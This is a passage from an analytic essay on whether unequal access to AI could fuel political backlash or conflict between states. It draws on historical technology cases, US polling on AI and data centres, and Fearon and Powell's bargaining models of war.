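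Another obvious cause of the 1977 result is that Gandhi had suspended civil liberties for 21 months, jailed her opponents and overseen a campaign of forced sterilisation. A national event can't explain why Congress lost more support in some districts than in others, but the sterilisation campaign was harshest in the north, where many of the irrigated wheat districts are, so it could explain some of the difference. Dasgupta's evidence doesn't depend on this one election, because it covers more than 20,000 races over three decades.

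Broadstreet's *Technological shocks and democratic politics* describes a similar study of the land above the Ogallala aquifer, a huge underground water supply in the American Great Plains. Changes in farm technology there contributed to a long shift towards the Republican party. Farmers who gained from a technology brought down a ruling party in one country and moved towards a conservative party in another.

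Frankel and Dasgupta studied different people and different outcomes, so their findings are compatible. The people with the least access were poor, scattered and dependent on the landowners for work, while those who gained had money, caste associations and a clear demand. If AI follows the Indian pattern, its political effects may come less from people without access than from groups it makes rich or capable enough to demand more power.

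The gap in access also shrank. Hazell and Ramasamy, in *The Green Revolution reconsidered*, found that nearly all small farmers eventually adopted the seeds, though late. Small farmers and landless labourers gained proportionally as much as large farmers. Proportional gains still widen the gap in money, but the outcome was much better than Frankel's early evidence suggested.

Discontent could also have turned against groups other than landowners or the government. *Technology in Agriculture and Religious Conflict* (Bhattacharya, 2024) tested whether the seeds affected riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1957 to 1985. The only statistically significant effect was that riots lasted up to 1% longer, or about half an hour for a two-day riot. Effects on the number of riots and deaths were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Bhattacharya suspects that mechanisation left labourers with less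 work and therefore less to lose by rioting, but such a small effect gives the idea little support.

### Printing and the Reformation

Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg built Europe's first printing press with movable type in Mainz. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press. The press, together with cheaper paper and better ink, cut the price of books by about 85%.

Before 1450, knowledge was expensive and the Church controlled much of it. Most people still couldn't read afterwards, but many more priests, scholars and townspeople could get hold of a text. Martin Luther began publicly attacking Church abuses in 1517, and by 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers also printed pamphlets of about eight pages, which were easy to hide and could be read aloud to people who couldn't read.

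Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that cities with at least one printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600 than cities without one. In a 2012 version of the paper, Rubin put the gap at 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The gap may have shrunk because printing spread to other cities and because politics increasingly determined which places stayed Protestant.

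A press in the same city mattered because books were expensive to transport. Printers didn't have to worry about copyright, so a successful pamphlet usually spread when someone in the next city reprinted it. Printing may also have made merchants and other townspeople more ambitious, and so more willing to challenge the Church. Rubin's data can't fully separate this effect from that of the pamphlets.

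Printers tended to settle in large, rich cities, which may have been more open to new religious ideas anyway. Rubin therefore estimated printing's effect using each city's distance from Mainz, where the first printers learned their trade before spreading outwards. He also adjusted for distance to Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers Luther and Huldrych Zwingli were based. These adjustments change the result considerably. In the raw data, cities with a press were somewhat less likely to become Protestant, and many early presses were in Italy, which stayed Catholic. The estimate is right only if, after these adjustments, being near Mainz affected religion through printing alone.

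Printing also played a part in the German Peasants' War of 1524 and 1525, in which as many as 300,000 people took up arms and the nobles' forces killed up to 100,000. The rebels' best-known demands, the Twelve Articles, came out in about 25,000 copies within two months. The historian Thomas Kaufmann argues that printing joined what would have been separate local protests into one uprising. His claim is hard to test, and estimates of how much people printed rely on the copies that later collectors chose to keep.

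The Twelve Articles called for an end to serfdom, fairer rents, access to forests and the right of each community to choose its own pastor, but they didn't ask for books. In this case conflict followed wider access to knowledge, because people with existing grievances could now share them and learn that others agreed. Mobile phones had a similar effect on protest in Africa during hard times.

### American farms without electricity

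In the early 1930s about nine in ten homes in American cities had electricity, compared with about one in ten farms. Farm families could see the difference when they drove into town in the evening, looked at the lit shop windows and went home to kerosene lamps. Many farm women carried water by hand every day because they had no electric pump. Private power companies thought building miles of line for so few customers would cost too much, or asked farmers to pay for the line themselves.

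Farmers at the time were capable of rebelling. In 1932 and 1933 the Farmers' Holiday Association blocked roads in the Midwest to keep food off the market and raise prices. Crowds at farm auctions intimidated outsiders into not bidding, bought their neighbours' property for pennies and gave it back. In April 1933 a mob in Le Mars, Iowa, dragged a judge from his courtroom and threatened to hang him because he would not promise to stop foreclosures.

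These farmers had leaders, numbers and a willingness to use force, but they used them to fight low prices and the loss of their farms, not their lack of electricity. Going without electricity made life harder, but foreclosure could force them out of farming. Electricity in town also left them little worse off, because most of its benefits, such as better light in a shop, did not depend on farmers going without it.

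Discontent over unequal access to electricity led to political action and self-help. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans for building power lines. Farmers formed hundreds of cooperatives, typically paying $5 each to join, and built the lines that private companies had refused to build. By the mid-1950s nearly all farms had electricity.

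Farmers might not have put up with their lack of electricity forever. Roosevelt's government was trying to calm an angry countryside, and it offered farmers price support and help with their debts as well as electricity. Without that help, unequal access to electricity might have become another grievance in a larger revolt.

### Households without broadband

In 2021, 43% of American adults with household incomes below $30,000 had no broadband at home, according to the Pew Research Center. When schools moved lessons online during the pandemic, children without a good connection fell behind classmates who had one. In August 2020, people across the country shared a photograph of two girls in Salinas, California, doing schoolwork outside a Taco Bell because they needed its Wi-Fi.

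The photograph led to donations and political promises, but not to a movement of people without broadband. Many households managed with a smartphone, a library or a relative's connection. Some towns built their own networks, and some of the electricity cooperatives that farmers had set up in the 1930s began laying fibre. In 2021 Congress set aside about $65 billion for broadband.

In June 2024, a federal discount on internet bills ended because Congress let the money run out. Earlier that year, about 23 million households were receiving the discount, usually $30 a month. Van Zomeren and colleagues' research would suggest that a sudden loss like this should provoke more protest than a long-standing gap. Unrest did not follow, and internet access was a minor issue in that year's election. But losing a discount is less harmful than losing the service, and many households kept their connection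 and paid more.

Some of the discontent over slow internet connections may have become part of a broader complaint. In *The Politics of Resentment* (2016), the political scientist Katherine Cramer describes rural people in Wisconsin who believed that cities received more than their fair share of public money, power and respect. Someone with this view may see a slow connection as further evidence. An election study could easily miss the effect of broadband, because such a voter would mention the neglect of rural areas rather than the connection.

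### Displacement, exclusion and new power

| Case | Who gained first | Who lacked it or lost out | What people resented | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–1816 | Textile employers | Croppers and knitters | Lost work, lower pay and shoddy goods | Machine breaking, troops and executions |
| Captain Swing, 1830 | Landowners and large farmers | Farm labourers | Lost winter work, on top of other hardships | More than 3,000 incidents |
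| Green Revolution: those left behind | Large farmers | Small farmers, tenants and labourers | Evictions, low pay and a widening gap | Local unrest, some of it deadly |
| Green Revolution: those who gained | Farmers with enough land | Not applicable | Too little say over prices and supplies | New parties and the defeat of Congress |
| Printing | Printers and literate townspeople | Most people, who couldn't read | Church abuses, serfdom and rents | The Reformation and help in spreading a revolt |
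| Farm electricity, 1930s | City households | Nine in ten farms | Refusal of companies to build lines | Cooperatives and federal loans |
| Home broadband | Richer and urban households | Poorer and rural households | Cost, slow service and neglect | Lobbying, local networks and public money |

Displacement caused the most direct violence in these cases. People lost something they already had, at a time they could name, because of a particular employer. Newly empowered groups caused the largest political changes. Exclusion alone led mostly to lobbying and self-help, and the excluded often got the technology later.

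However, the cases differ in political rights as well as in the type of grievance. English farm labourers in 1830 and German peasants in 1525 could not vote. The excluded Americans lived in a rich democracy where they could vote, form cooperatives and petition Congress. The peaceful outcomes might be due to democracy rather than the nature of exclusion.

When industrial robots displaced workers in Western European democracies, people reacted mainly by changing how they voted, not by breaking machines. This is some evidence that democracy makes displacement less violent. An example of exclusion without democracy or wealth is the several hundred million people in Africa who have no electricity. Their lack of it has seldom caused a revolt by itself.

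Madagascar is an exception. In September 2025 young people in the capital began protesting against power and water cuts. Security forces killed some of the protesters, and the protests widened to include complaints about corruption. In October part of the army sided with the protesters and the president fled. Only about a third of the population had electricity, but the protests began among people in the city who expected a service and kept losing it. Unequal access may therefore be most dangerous when people depend on a technology and then find it unreliable, especially under a government they already distrust.

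None of the revolts in the table fits the simplest version of the argument, in which people revolt because others have a useful technology and they don't. But these few cases can't show how often unequal technology leads to conflict.

### How AI could break the pattern

AI is spreading much faster than most of these technologies did. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, 44 years before the Swing riots, and Gutenberg's press was more than 60 years old when Luther began his protest. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had 1.2 billion weekly users less than four years later.

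Speed matters because a slow decline gives people time to leave an occupation. Suppose about 3.5% of its workers retire each year. If the number of jobs halves over 20 years, it falls by about 3.4% a year, so employers can cut jobs by not replacing people who retire. If it halves over three years, it falls by about 21% a year, and most of the people who lose their jobs will be far from retirement. Caprettini and Voth point out that more recent technologies displaced workers such as telephone operators fairly gradually, whereas threshing had been the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties. They warn that unrest over jobs lost to technology has been rare but might not remain so.

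AI can do many kinds of work, so it could take away the alternative jobs that made the Swing riots milder near industrial towns. A labourer displaced by a threshing machine could look for work in a mill because the machine only threshed grain. A translator who retrains as a copywriter may find that AI does that work too. The range of jobs affected might also make revolt harder to organise. The farm labourers of 1830 lived in the same villages, lost the same work in the same season and knew which barn held the machine. People who lose work to AI may be spread across many firms and towns, with no obvious place to gather.

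The farm electricity and seed cases ended well partly because latecomers got much the same technology as everyone else. Electricity on a farm in 1950 was as good as electricity in Chicago, and a small farmer's seeds grew as well as a large farmer's if they had enough water and fertiliser. AI comes in different qualities and keeps improving, so people who get last year's model may still have to compete with people who have this year's. People would find it harder to be patient if that gap never closed than they did while waiting for electricity.

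AI can also harm and help the same person, whereas earlier technologies harmed some people and helped others. Labourers who lost work to the threshing machine gained nothing from it that they could use against farmers. In India, the people whom technology pushed aside were mostly too weak to organise, while those who could organise had gained from it. A graduate who loses a job to AI can still use an assistant to write speeches, study the law and help run a campaign, so AI may leave more people both pushed aside and able to organise.

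## What is the present backlash against AI about?

Most Americans worry that AI will eliminate jobs, weaken privacy and escape human control, and most oppose new data centres near their homes. Pollsters rarely ask about unequal access, but the answers they have suggest that few opponents of AI want a better assistant and can't get one.

### How unpopular is AI?

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited people at random, and leaves out online polls that anyone can join. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the size of the gap depended on the question.

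In a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 52% of Americans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% said both equally. In October, Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, with no middle option, and 42% said good and 57% said bad. Many Americans evidently have mixed feelings, and which way they lean depends on the answers a poll offers. In the October poll, they were almost evenly split on whether AI was good or bad for them personally, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). But strong feelings were mostly negative, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

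*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of U.S. adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Among adults under 30, however, concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, although they use chatbots more than any other age group.

The October poll also asked people to rate particular risks. The share who rated each risk high was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people becoming unable to make decisions without AI, 54% for growing economic inequality and 33% for human extinction. Worry about inequality was similar across income groups, but 66% of Democrats rated the risk high, compared with 36% of Republicans. The question did not distinguish inequality caused by some people having better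 AI from inequality caused by AI making its owners rich.

A list of risks can suggest worries that people wouldn't have raised themselves. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that when a June poll asked voters to describe AI in their own words, only 5% mentioned jobs and 1% mentioned stopping data centres. The most common answers were that AI was innovative or helpful (14%) and that it was a bad idea (14%). None of the categories Fox News lists is about access to AI.

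Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In September, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

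### Income, education and AI use

If unequal access were driving the backlash, poorer people and those who don't use AI should be the most hostile. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a February survey of 5,119 adults by family income. The middle group earned about $51,900 to $155,600 a year, adjusted to a household of three.

| | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
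|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 41% | 49% | 66% |
| Expect AI to be bad for society | 40% | 42% | 33% |
| Expect AI to be bad for them personally | 32% | 32% | 24% |
| Expect AI to be good for them personally | 17% | 22% | 34% |
| Not sure how AI will affect them | 27% | 16% | 11% |

Upper-income people are less negative about AI, but lower- and middle-income people have nearly identical fears despite using AI at different rates. Hope varies more than fear, with upper-income people twice as likely as lower-income people to expect a personal benefit. This could become a grievance if the benefits arrive and poorer people still don't share in them, but for now many poorer people don't know what to expect.

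Differences by education don't fit the access explanation well either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, half of college graduates used AI regularly, but graduates were also the most worried about losing their jobs to it (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*).

The best evidence on AI use comes from a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups their answers by how often they had used AI in the past month: not at all, up to a few times, or many times or almost every day.

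| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be bad for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect AI to be bad for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Expect AI to be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect AI to be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Non-users are much more negative about AI in general. That difference remains after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion, but the survey can't show whether using AI makes people like it or disliking it keeps them from using it. The three groups hardly differ in their views on jobs, privacy and data centres. Giving non-users an assistant might therefore improve their overall opinion of AI without changing the complaints that lead to organised opposition.

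### Opposition to data centres

Data centres have become the main target of organised opposition. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), people have protested against them in dozens of states, and New York and Texas have paused permits for large ones. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer. The increase was just as large among the majority of participants who answered both surveys, so it wasn't due to different people taking part. Participants' general opinion of AI did not change significantly over the same months.

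Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports even higher opposition in March, at 71%. Gallup asked specifically about data centres for AI, while the Annenberg question didn't mention AI and let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, which a quarter did in the summer. For comparison, 53% told Gallup they would oppose a nuclear power plant in their area.

Gallup then asked opponents for their reasons. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining reasons concerned AI itself. Opposition did not differ meaningfully by income, education, or whether people lived in a city or the country.

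Data centres are already causing problems for some communities. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* describes a Mississippi data centre where SpaceX's AI division added gas turbines despite a lawsuit over alleged violations of the Clean Air Act. Residents around Lake Tahoe don't know who will supply their electricity from May 2027, because their current supplier has decided to concentrate on data centres.

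Some opponents would change their minds for money. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed 3,200 adults and asked those who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to all 24,000 residents of a typical county would cost $240 million. But 22% wanted more than $1 million, and respondents lose nothing by naming a high price in a survey.

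The price also rose with income, from a median of $10,000 in households earning under $75,000 to $50,000 in those earning over $150,000. As a share of income, the amounts are similar: $10,000 is a fifth of a $50,000 income, and $50,000 is a quarter of a $200,000 income. Richer people therefore don't necessarily mind data centres more, but companies would still find it cheaper to buy consent in poor places.

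Opposition to data centres has continued to grow. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that 75% of 2,045 registered voters polled in August opposed a data centre near their community. Only 4% strongly supported one, down from 13% a year earlier. President Donald Trump has accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty.

### The midterm elections

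*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue in the November 2026 elections. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided the election result outside some local races and ballot measures. However, campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favour stronger safety rules did well. In Transformer's view, this makes strict legislation much more likely.

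An issue can be prominent without deciding an election, so these accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Labow's figures help explain why AI might not have moved many votes between the parties. Six weeks before the election, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A voter who is angry about AI but sees no difference between the parties has little reason to switch. A ballot measure on a data centre, by contrast, lets people vote directly on what they object to.

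### Lawsuits, strikes and an open letter

Nine days after the election, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, reports that the suit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If the suit succeeded, nobody, rich or poor, would get access to better models.

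Workers have mostly wanted control over how employers use AI. Video game performers in the American union SAG-AFTRA went on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over digital copies of their voices and movements. The agreement that followed requires companies to get a performer's consent before making such copies.

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that the letter names large-scale job loss as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and calls for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, so not all the signatories should be counted as opponents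 of AI.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, came closer to complaining about access in a separate statement. He warned against letting market forces play out and "risking leaving most citizens behind". People could be left behind because they lack good AI, but also because they lose their jobs or own no shares in AI companies.

### Britain and Chile

In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of recordings of empty studios. They were protesting against a British government proposal to let companies train AI on copyrighted music unless the owners opted out. Many of these musicians could easily afford the best AI, but they wanted the right to refuse companies permission to use their work.

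Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, fought a planned Google data centre that would have used groundwater for cooling during a long drought. In 2024 an environmental court partly withdrew the project's permit, and Google said it would start again with a design that needed much less water. The residents' complaint closely resembles that of American opponents, even though Chile is poorer and has less access to AI.

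### Attacks on AI targets

Violence over AI has been rare, but two attacks in the United States in April 2026 drew wide attention. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Later that week, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Federal prosecutors said he had also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and was carrying a document about the danger of AI wiping out humanity. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

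The note was a complaint about a local project, and the document expressed a fear of extinction. Neither contained a demand for better access to AI. Two attacks are too few to show what future attackers will want, and people who resort to violence may have very different views from the millions who tell pollsters they are concerned.

People who damage AI property aren't always protesting against AI. In June 2025, protesters against immigration raids in Los Angeles burned several of Waymo's driverless cars.

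### Six kinds of grievance

The complaints fall into six groups, which differ in whether better access to AI would help.

| Grievance | Example | Would better access settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years | Mostly not |
| Concentrated wealth and power | Voters see technology companies as a greater threat than the government | Partly, if access also spread income or control |
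| Local costs | Opponents of data centres worry about water, energy and noise | No, and more AI use could require more data centres |
| Unwanted imposition | Musicians object to companies training AI on their work | No |
| Danger | 73% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | No, and wider access could increase some dangers |
| Lack of access | O'Malley, the British writer, keeps running out of tokens | Yes |

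The jobs figure comes from McClain and Park, and was 64% two years earlier. The human survival figure, which Roser reports from a September Quinnipiac University poll, includes 38% who were very concerned.

One person can hold several of these grievances. A graduate may fear losing work to AI, dislike the billionaires who own it and object to a data centre next door. In the University of Virginia survey, nearly 80% of both supporters and opponents of a local data centre had considered all five factors it asked about, which included AI development and local effects. Politicians can therefore unite people with different complaints against a project, but those people may disagree about what should happen next. For example, stopping a data centre would satisfy a neighbour worried about water but wouldn't help the graduate find a job.

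### Do opponents want better AI?

If lack of access were a major cause of the backlash, many opponents would say that they wanted good AI and couldn't get it. Gottfried and colleagues report that in the February survey, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. This is an imperfect test, because someone might want AI to develop more slowly and still want a fair share of what already exists.

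In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45%, and not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%. Two-thirds said they were unlikely to use one in the next year.

This suggests that most American non-users stay away by choice, but some face barriers. Non-users make up 51% of adults, so the 29% of them who cited not knowing how to use chatbots as a major reason are about 15% of all adults. The 21% who thought they were at least somewhat likely to start using one within a year are about 11%. These groups are large enough to matter politically, though the survey doesn't show that they are angry.

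The survey also left out cost. Chatbots have free versions, so cost probably keeps few people from using one at all, but it could keep many from using a good one. These polls count people as users even if they have only a free chatbot and resent not being able to afford an agent. None of the polls measures whether people think others have better AI, or whether they think that is unfair.

The access explanation therefore fits the available evidence poorly, but pollsters haven't tested its strongest form. If lack of access contributes to the backlash, people who want better AI but can't afford it should be more hostile to AI companies than similar people who are satisfied with the AI they have.

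### Optimistic users

Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to how they had used Claude in May and June 2026. Some users mostly handed over whole tasks with little further input, while others worked back and forth with it. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their work over the next year. This held for all six aspects of work the survey covered, including pay, job security and meaning. The differences were largest for pay and the ability to find a new job.

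People may be optimistic because delegating has made them more productive, or they may delegate because they were already enthusiastic about AI. Anthropic found much the same pattern after accounting for how long people had used Claude, which is a rough measure of enthusiasm. But new users can be as enthusiastic as long-time users, so this doesn't settle the question.

The survey can't show what people without AI think, because everyone in it used Claude. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five sessions. Only 12% of the participants were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

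Even these users worried about other people's jobs. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. A programmer can expect AI to raise their own pay and still think it will be bad for employment, which may explain why heavy users in the Annenberg survey were as pessimistic about jobs as non-users.

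Heavy users of AI don't seem to worry less about their own jobs either. In the spring, 31% of them told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 26% of non-users. But 43% of the non-users weren't working, and among people with a job, about 42% of heavy users and 46% of non-users were worried, a difference well within the margin of error.

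### Users and people who bear the costs

Frazier argues that the United States is dividing into people who use AI and people who bear its burdens. If so, the people with the worst assistants would also have the least secure jobs and live near the data centres. These overlapping grievances could make them the kind of group that research on mobilisation suggests is easier to organise.

Polls don't yet show a division between heavy users of AI and non-users. Heavy users oppose local data centres almost as often as non-users do, and they are just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that how much people used AI in the spring did not predict whether they opposed data centres in the summer. Young adults use AI the most and are also the most opposed to data centres, at 70%. Many Americans think they both use AI and pay for it.

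But most respondents to these polls don't live near a data centre and were saying how they would feel about one. The actual harms could still fall mainly on places where few people use AI. Rural counties already have lower use, and if companies choose sites where local consent is easy to get, poorer communities will get more of the noise and the strain on water supplies. A survey of people who live beside large data centres could test Frazier's claim much better than a national poll.

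Frazier's example shows how unequal access could cause anger that these polls would miss. He imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer uses it to deny a claim, and her largest competitor uses it to undercut her prices. Maria has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Someone in her position would probably be angry with her landlord, her insurer and her competitor. She might vote for a candidate who promised to control rents, and never tell a pollster that she wanted better AI.

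Addressing one grievance can also worsen another. Frazier notes that when tokens are scarce, the largest companies get them first. If protests stop enough data centres from opening, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive, and small businesses like Maria's may be the first to go without. A town that protects its water supply by blocking a data centre could therefore widen the access gap for people elsewhere.

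## Could gaps between countries lead to conflict between states?

Governments decide whether to attack a more advanced country, and they usually have strong reasons not to, even if their citizens resent it. An expected shift in power explains war better than resentment does, because it can convince leaders who would rather have peace that waiting is worse than fighting now. AI could cause such a shift between the United States and China, although nuclear weapons would make war between them extremely destructive. Most other countries can't threaten the countries that lead in AI, so a gap would affect their politics in other ways.

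### Why resentment seldom starts a war

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that because both sides lose something by fighting, there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to war. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting it. War is therefore worth 30 to each (50 − 20), and both governments would do better with any division that gives each side more than 30, even if they hate each other.

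Hatred can make a deal harder to reach. If it leads both governments to put the cost of war at 5 instead of 20, each will insist on at least 45, which leaves much less room for agreement. Hatred can also make compromise unpopular at home. Fearon accepts that irrational motives and domestic politics cause wars, but argues that we also need to explain why governments that understand the costs sometimes fail to agree.

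One reason states go to war is that each side has secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders believed their army could almost certainly beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies, but telling Russia how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

AI could create similar misjudgements. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government couldn't prove to a rival that it had a powerful new AI system for cyberattacks without helping the rival defend against it.

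### When a shift in power leads to war

The other reason is that a country growing stronger can't reliably promise to be restrained later. Fearon argues that the declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that later. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

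Powell (2006) worked out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war follows if the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could expect from fighting.

Imagine two countries that share income worth 100 this year and 100 next year. One is declining, with an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year. The winner takes all the income from then on, and war destroys 10% of it.

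If the declining country fights now, it can expect 144 (0.8 × 200 × 0.9). If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year the rising country could expect 72 from a war (0.8 × 100 × 0.9), so it will demand at least that much and leave the declining country at most 28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 128, and the declining country does better by attacking.

Both countries would prefer a deal that gave the declining country 150 and the rising one 50, since the rising country can expect only 36 from a war this year. But the rising country would have to hand over all of this year's income and half of next year's. Next year it could get 72 by fighting, so it would have no reason to accept 50.

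In Powell's terms, the amount the rising country can secure by force grows from 36 to 72, a shift of 36. The surplus is the 20 that an immediate war would destroy. The shift is larger than the surplus, so the countries fight.

The result changes if war is more destructive:

| Share of income that war destroys | Value of fighting now | Most the declining country can get by waiting | Does it attack? |
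|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 144 | 128 | Yes |
| 20% | 128 | 136 | No |
| 95% | 8 | 196 | No |

If the countries expect to share income for many years and care about the distant future almost as much as the present, one generous year makes little difference. Powell's condition for war then becomes:

shift in the chance of winning × share of value that survives war > share that war destroys

With a shift of 60 percentage points, as in the example, the condition holds only if war destroys less than 37.5% of what is at stake. Even with the largest possible shift, from certain victory to certain defeat, the condition fails if war destroys half of what is at stake. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than that.

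However, an attack on a nuclear power might not lead to nuclear war. If a limited strike had a 10% chance of causing a war that destroyed 95% of everything, the average loss would be 9.5%, and the model's condition could hold again. Most leaders would probably consider a 10% chance of losing 95% of everything much worse than a certain loss of 9.5%, but the model is reassuring only if they believe that escalation is likely.

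### Could AI shift power that much?

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that even AI far more capable than people is unlikely to undo the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. America's huge economic advantage hasn't changed that, so a larger one created by AI probably wouldn't either.

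To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once or stop every one of them from arriving. Destroying them all would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could fully test. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a smuggled bomb. If Fearon is right, neither part of Powell's condition holds between nuclear powers, because AI shifts power only slightly and war would do enormous damage.

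Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They note that some analysts think AI could locate submarines or make missile defence reliable. Leaders' beliefs also matter more than the facts. If the Chinese government expected American AI to find its submarines within a year, it would have the same reason to act whether or not it was right.

Rendall and colleagues still give several reasons to doubt that either country would start a war to stop the other's AI programme. Officials may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But American leaders did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a similar decision would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly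 improving itself.

Chinese leaders may not currently expect such a shift. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China are more likely than their counterparts in the United States to doubt that language models like today's will lead to superintelligence. This doubt makes an attack less likely for now, but leaders who changed their minds late would have less time to negotiate.

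Estimates of the risk differ widely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war and concludes that the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence is significant. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that would make such a war tempting but think it is much less likely.

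AI could also raise the stakes of an existing dispute, which is a more familiar danger. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a country that lost access to them would also weaken its position in AI. Fearon compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker, and AI would give both sides more reason to care about Taiwan.

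### Sabotage instead of war

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that governments would interfere with the AI project of any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. Such a rival could threaten other countries' survival if it kept control of a superintelligent system, and the system might threaten everyone if the rival lost control of it. Interfering with the project would also cost far less than war.

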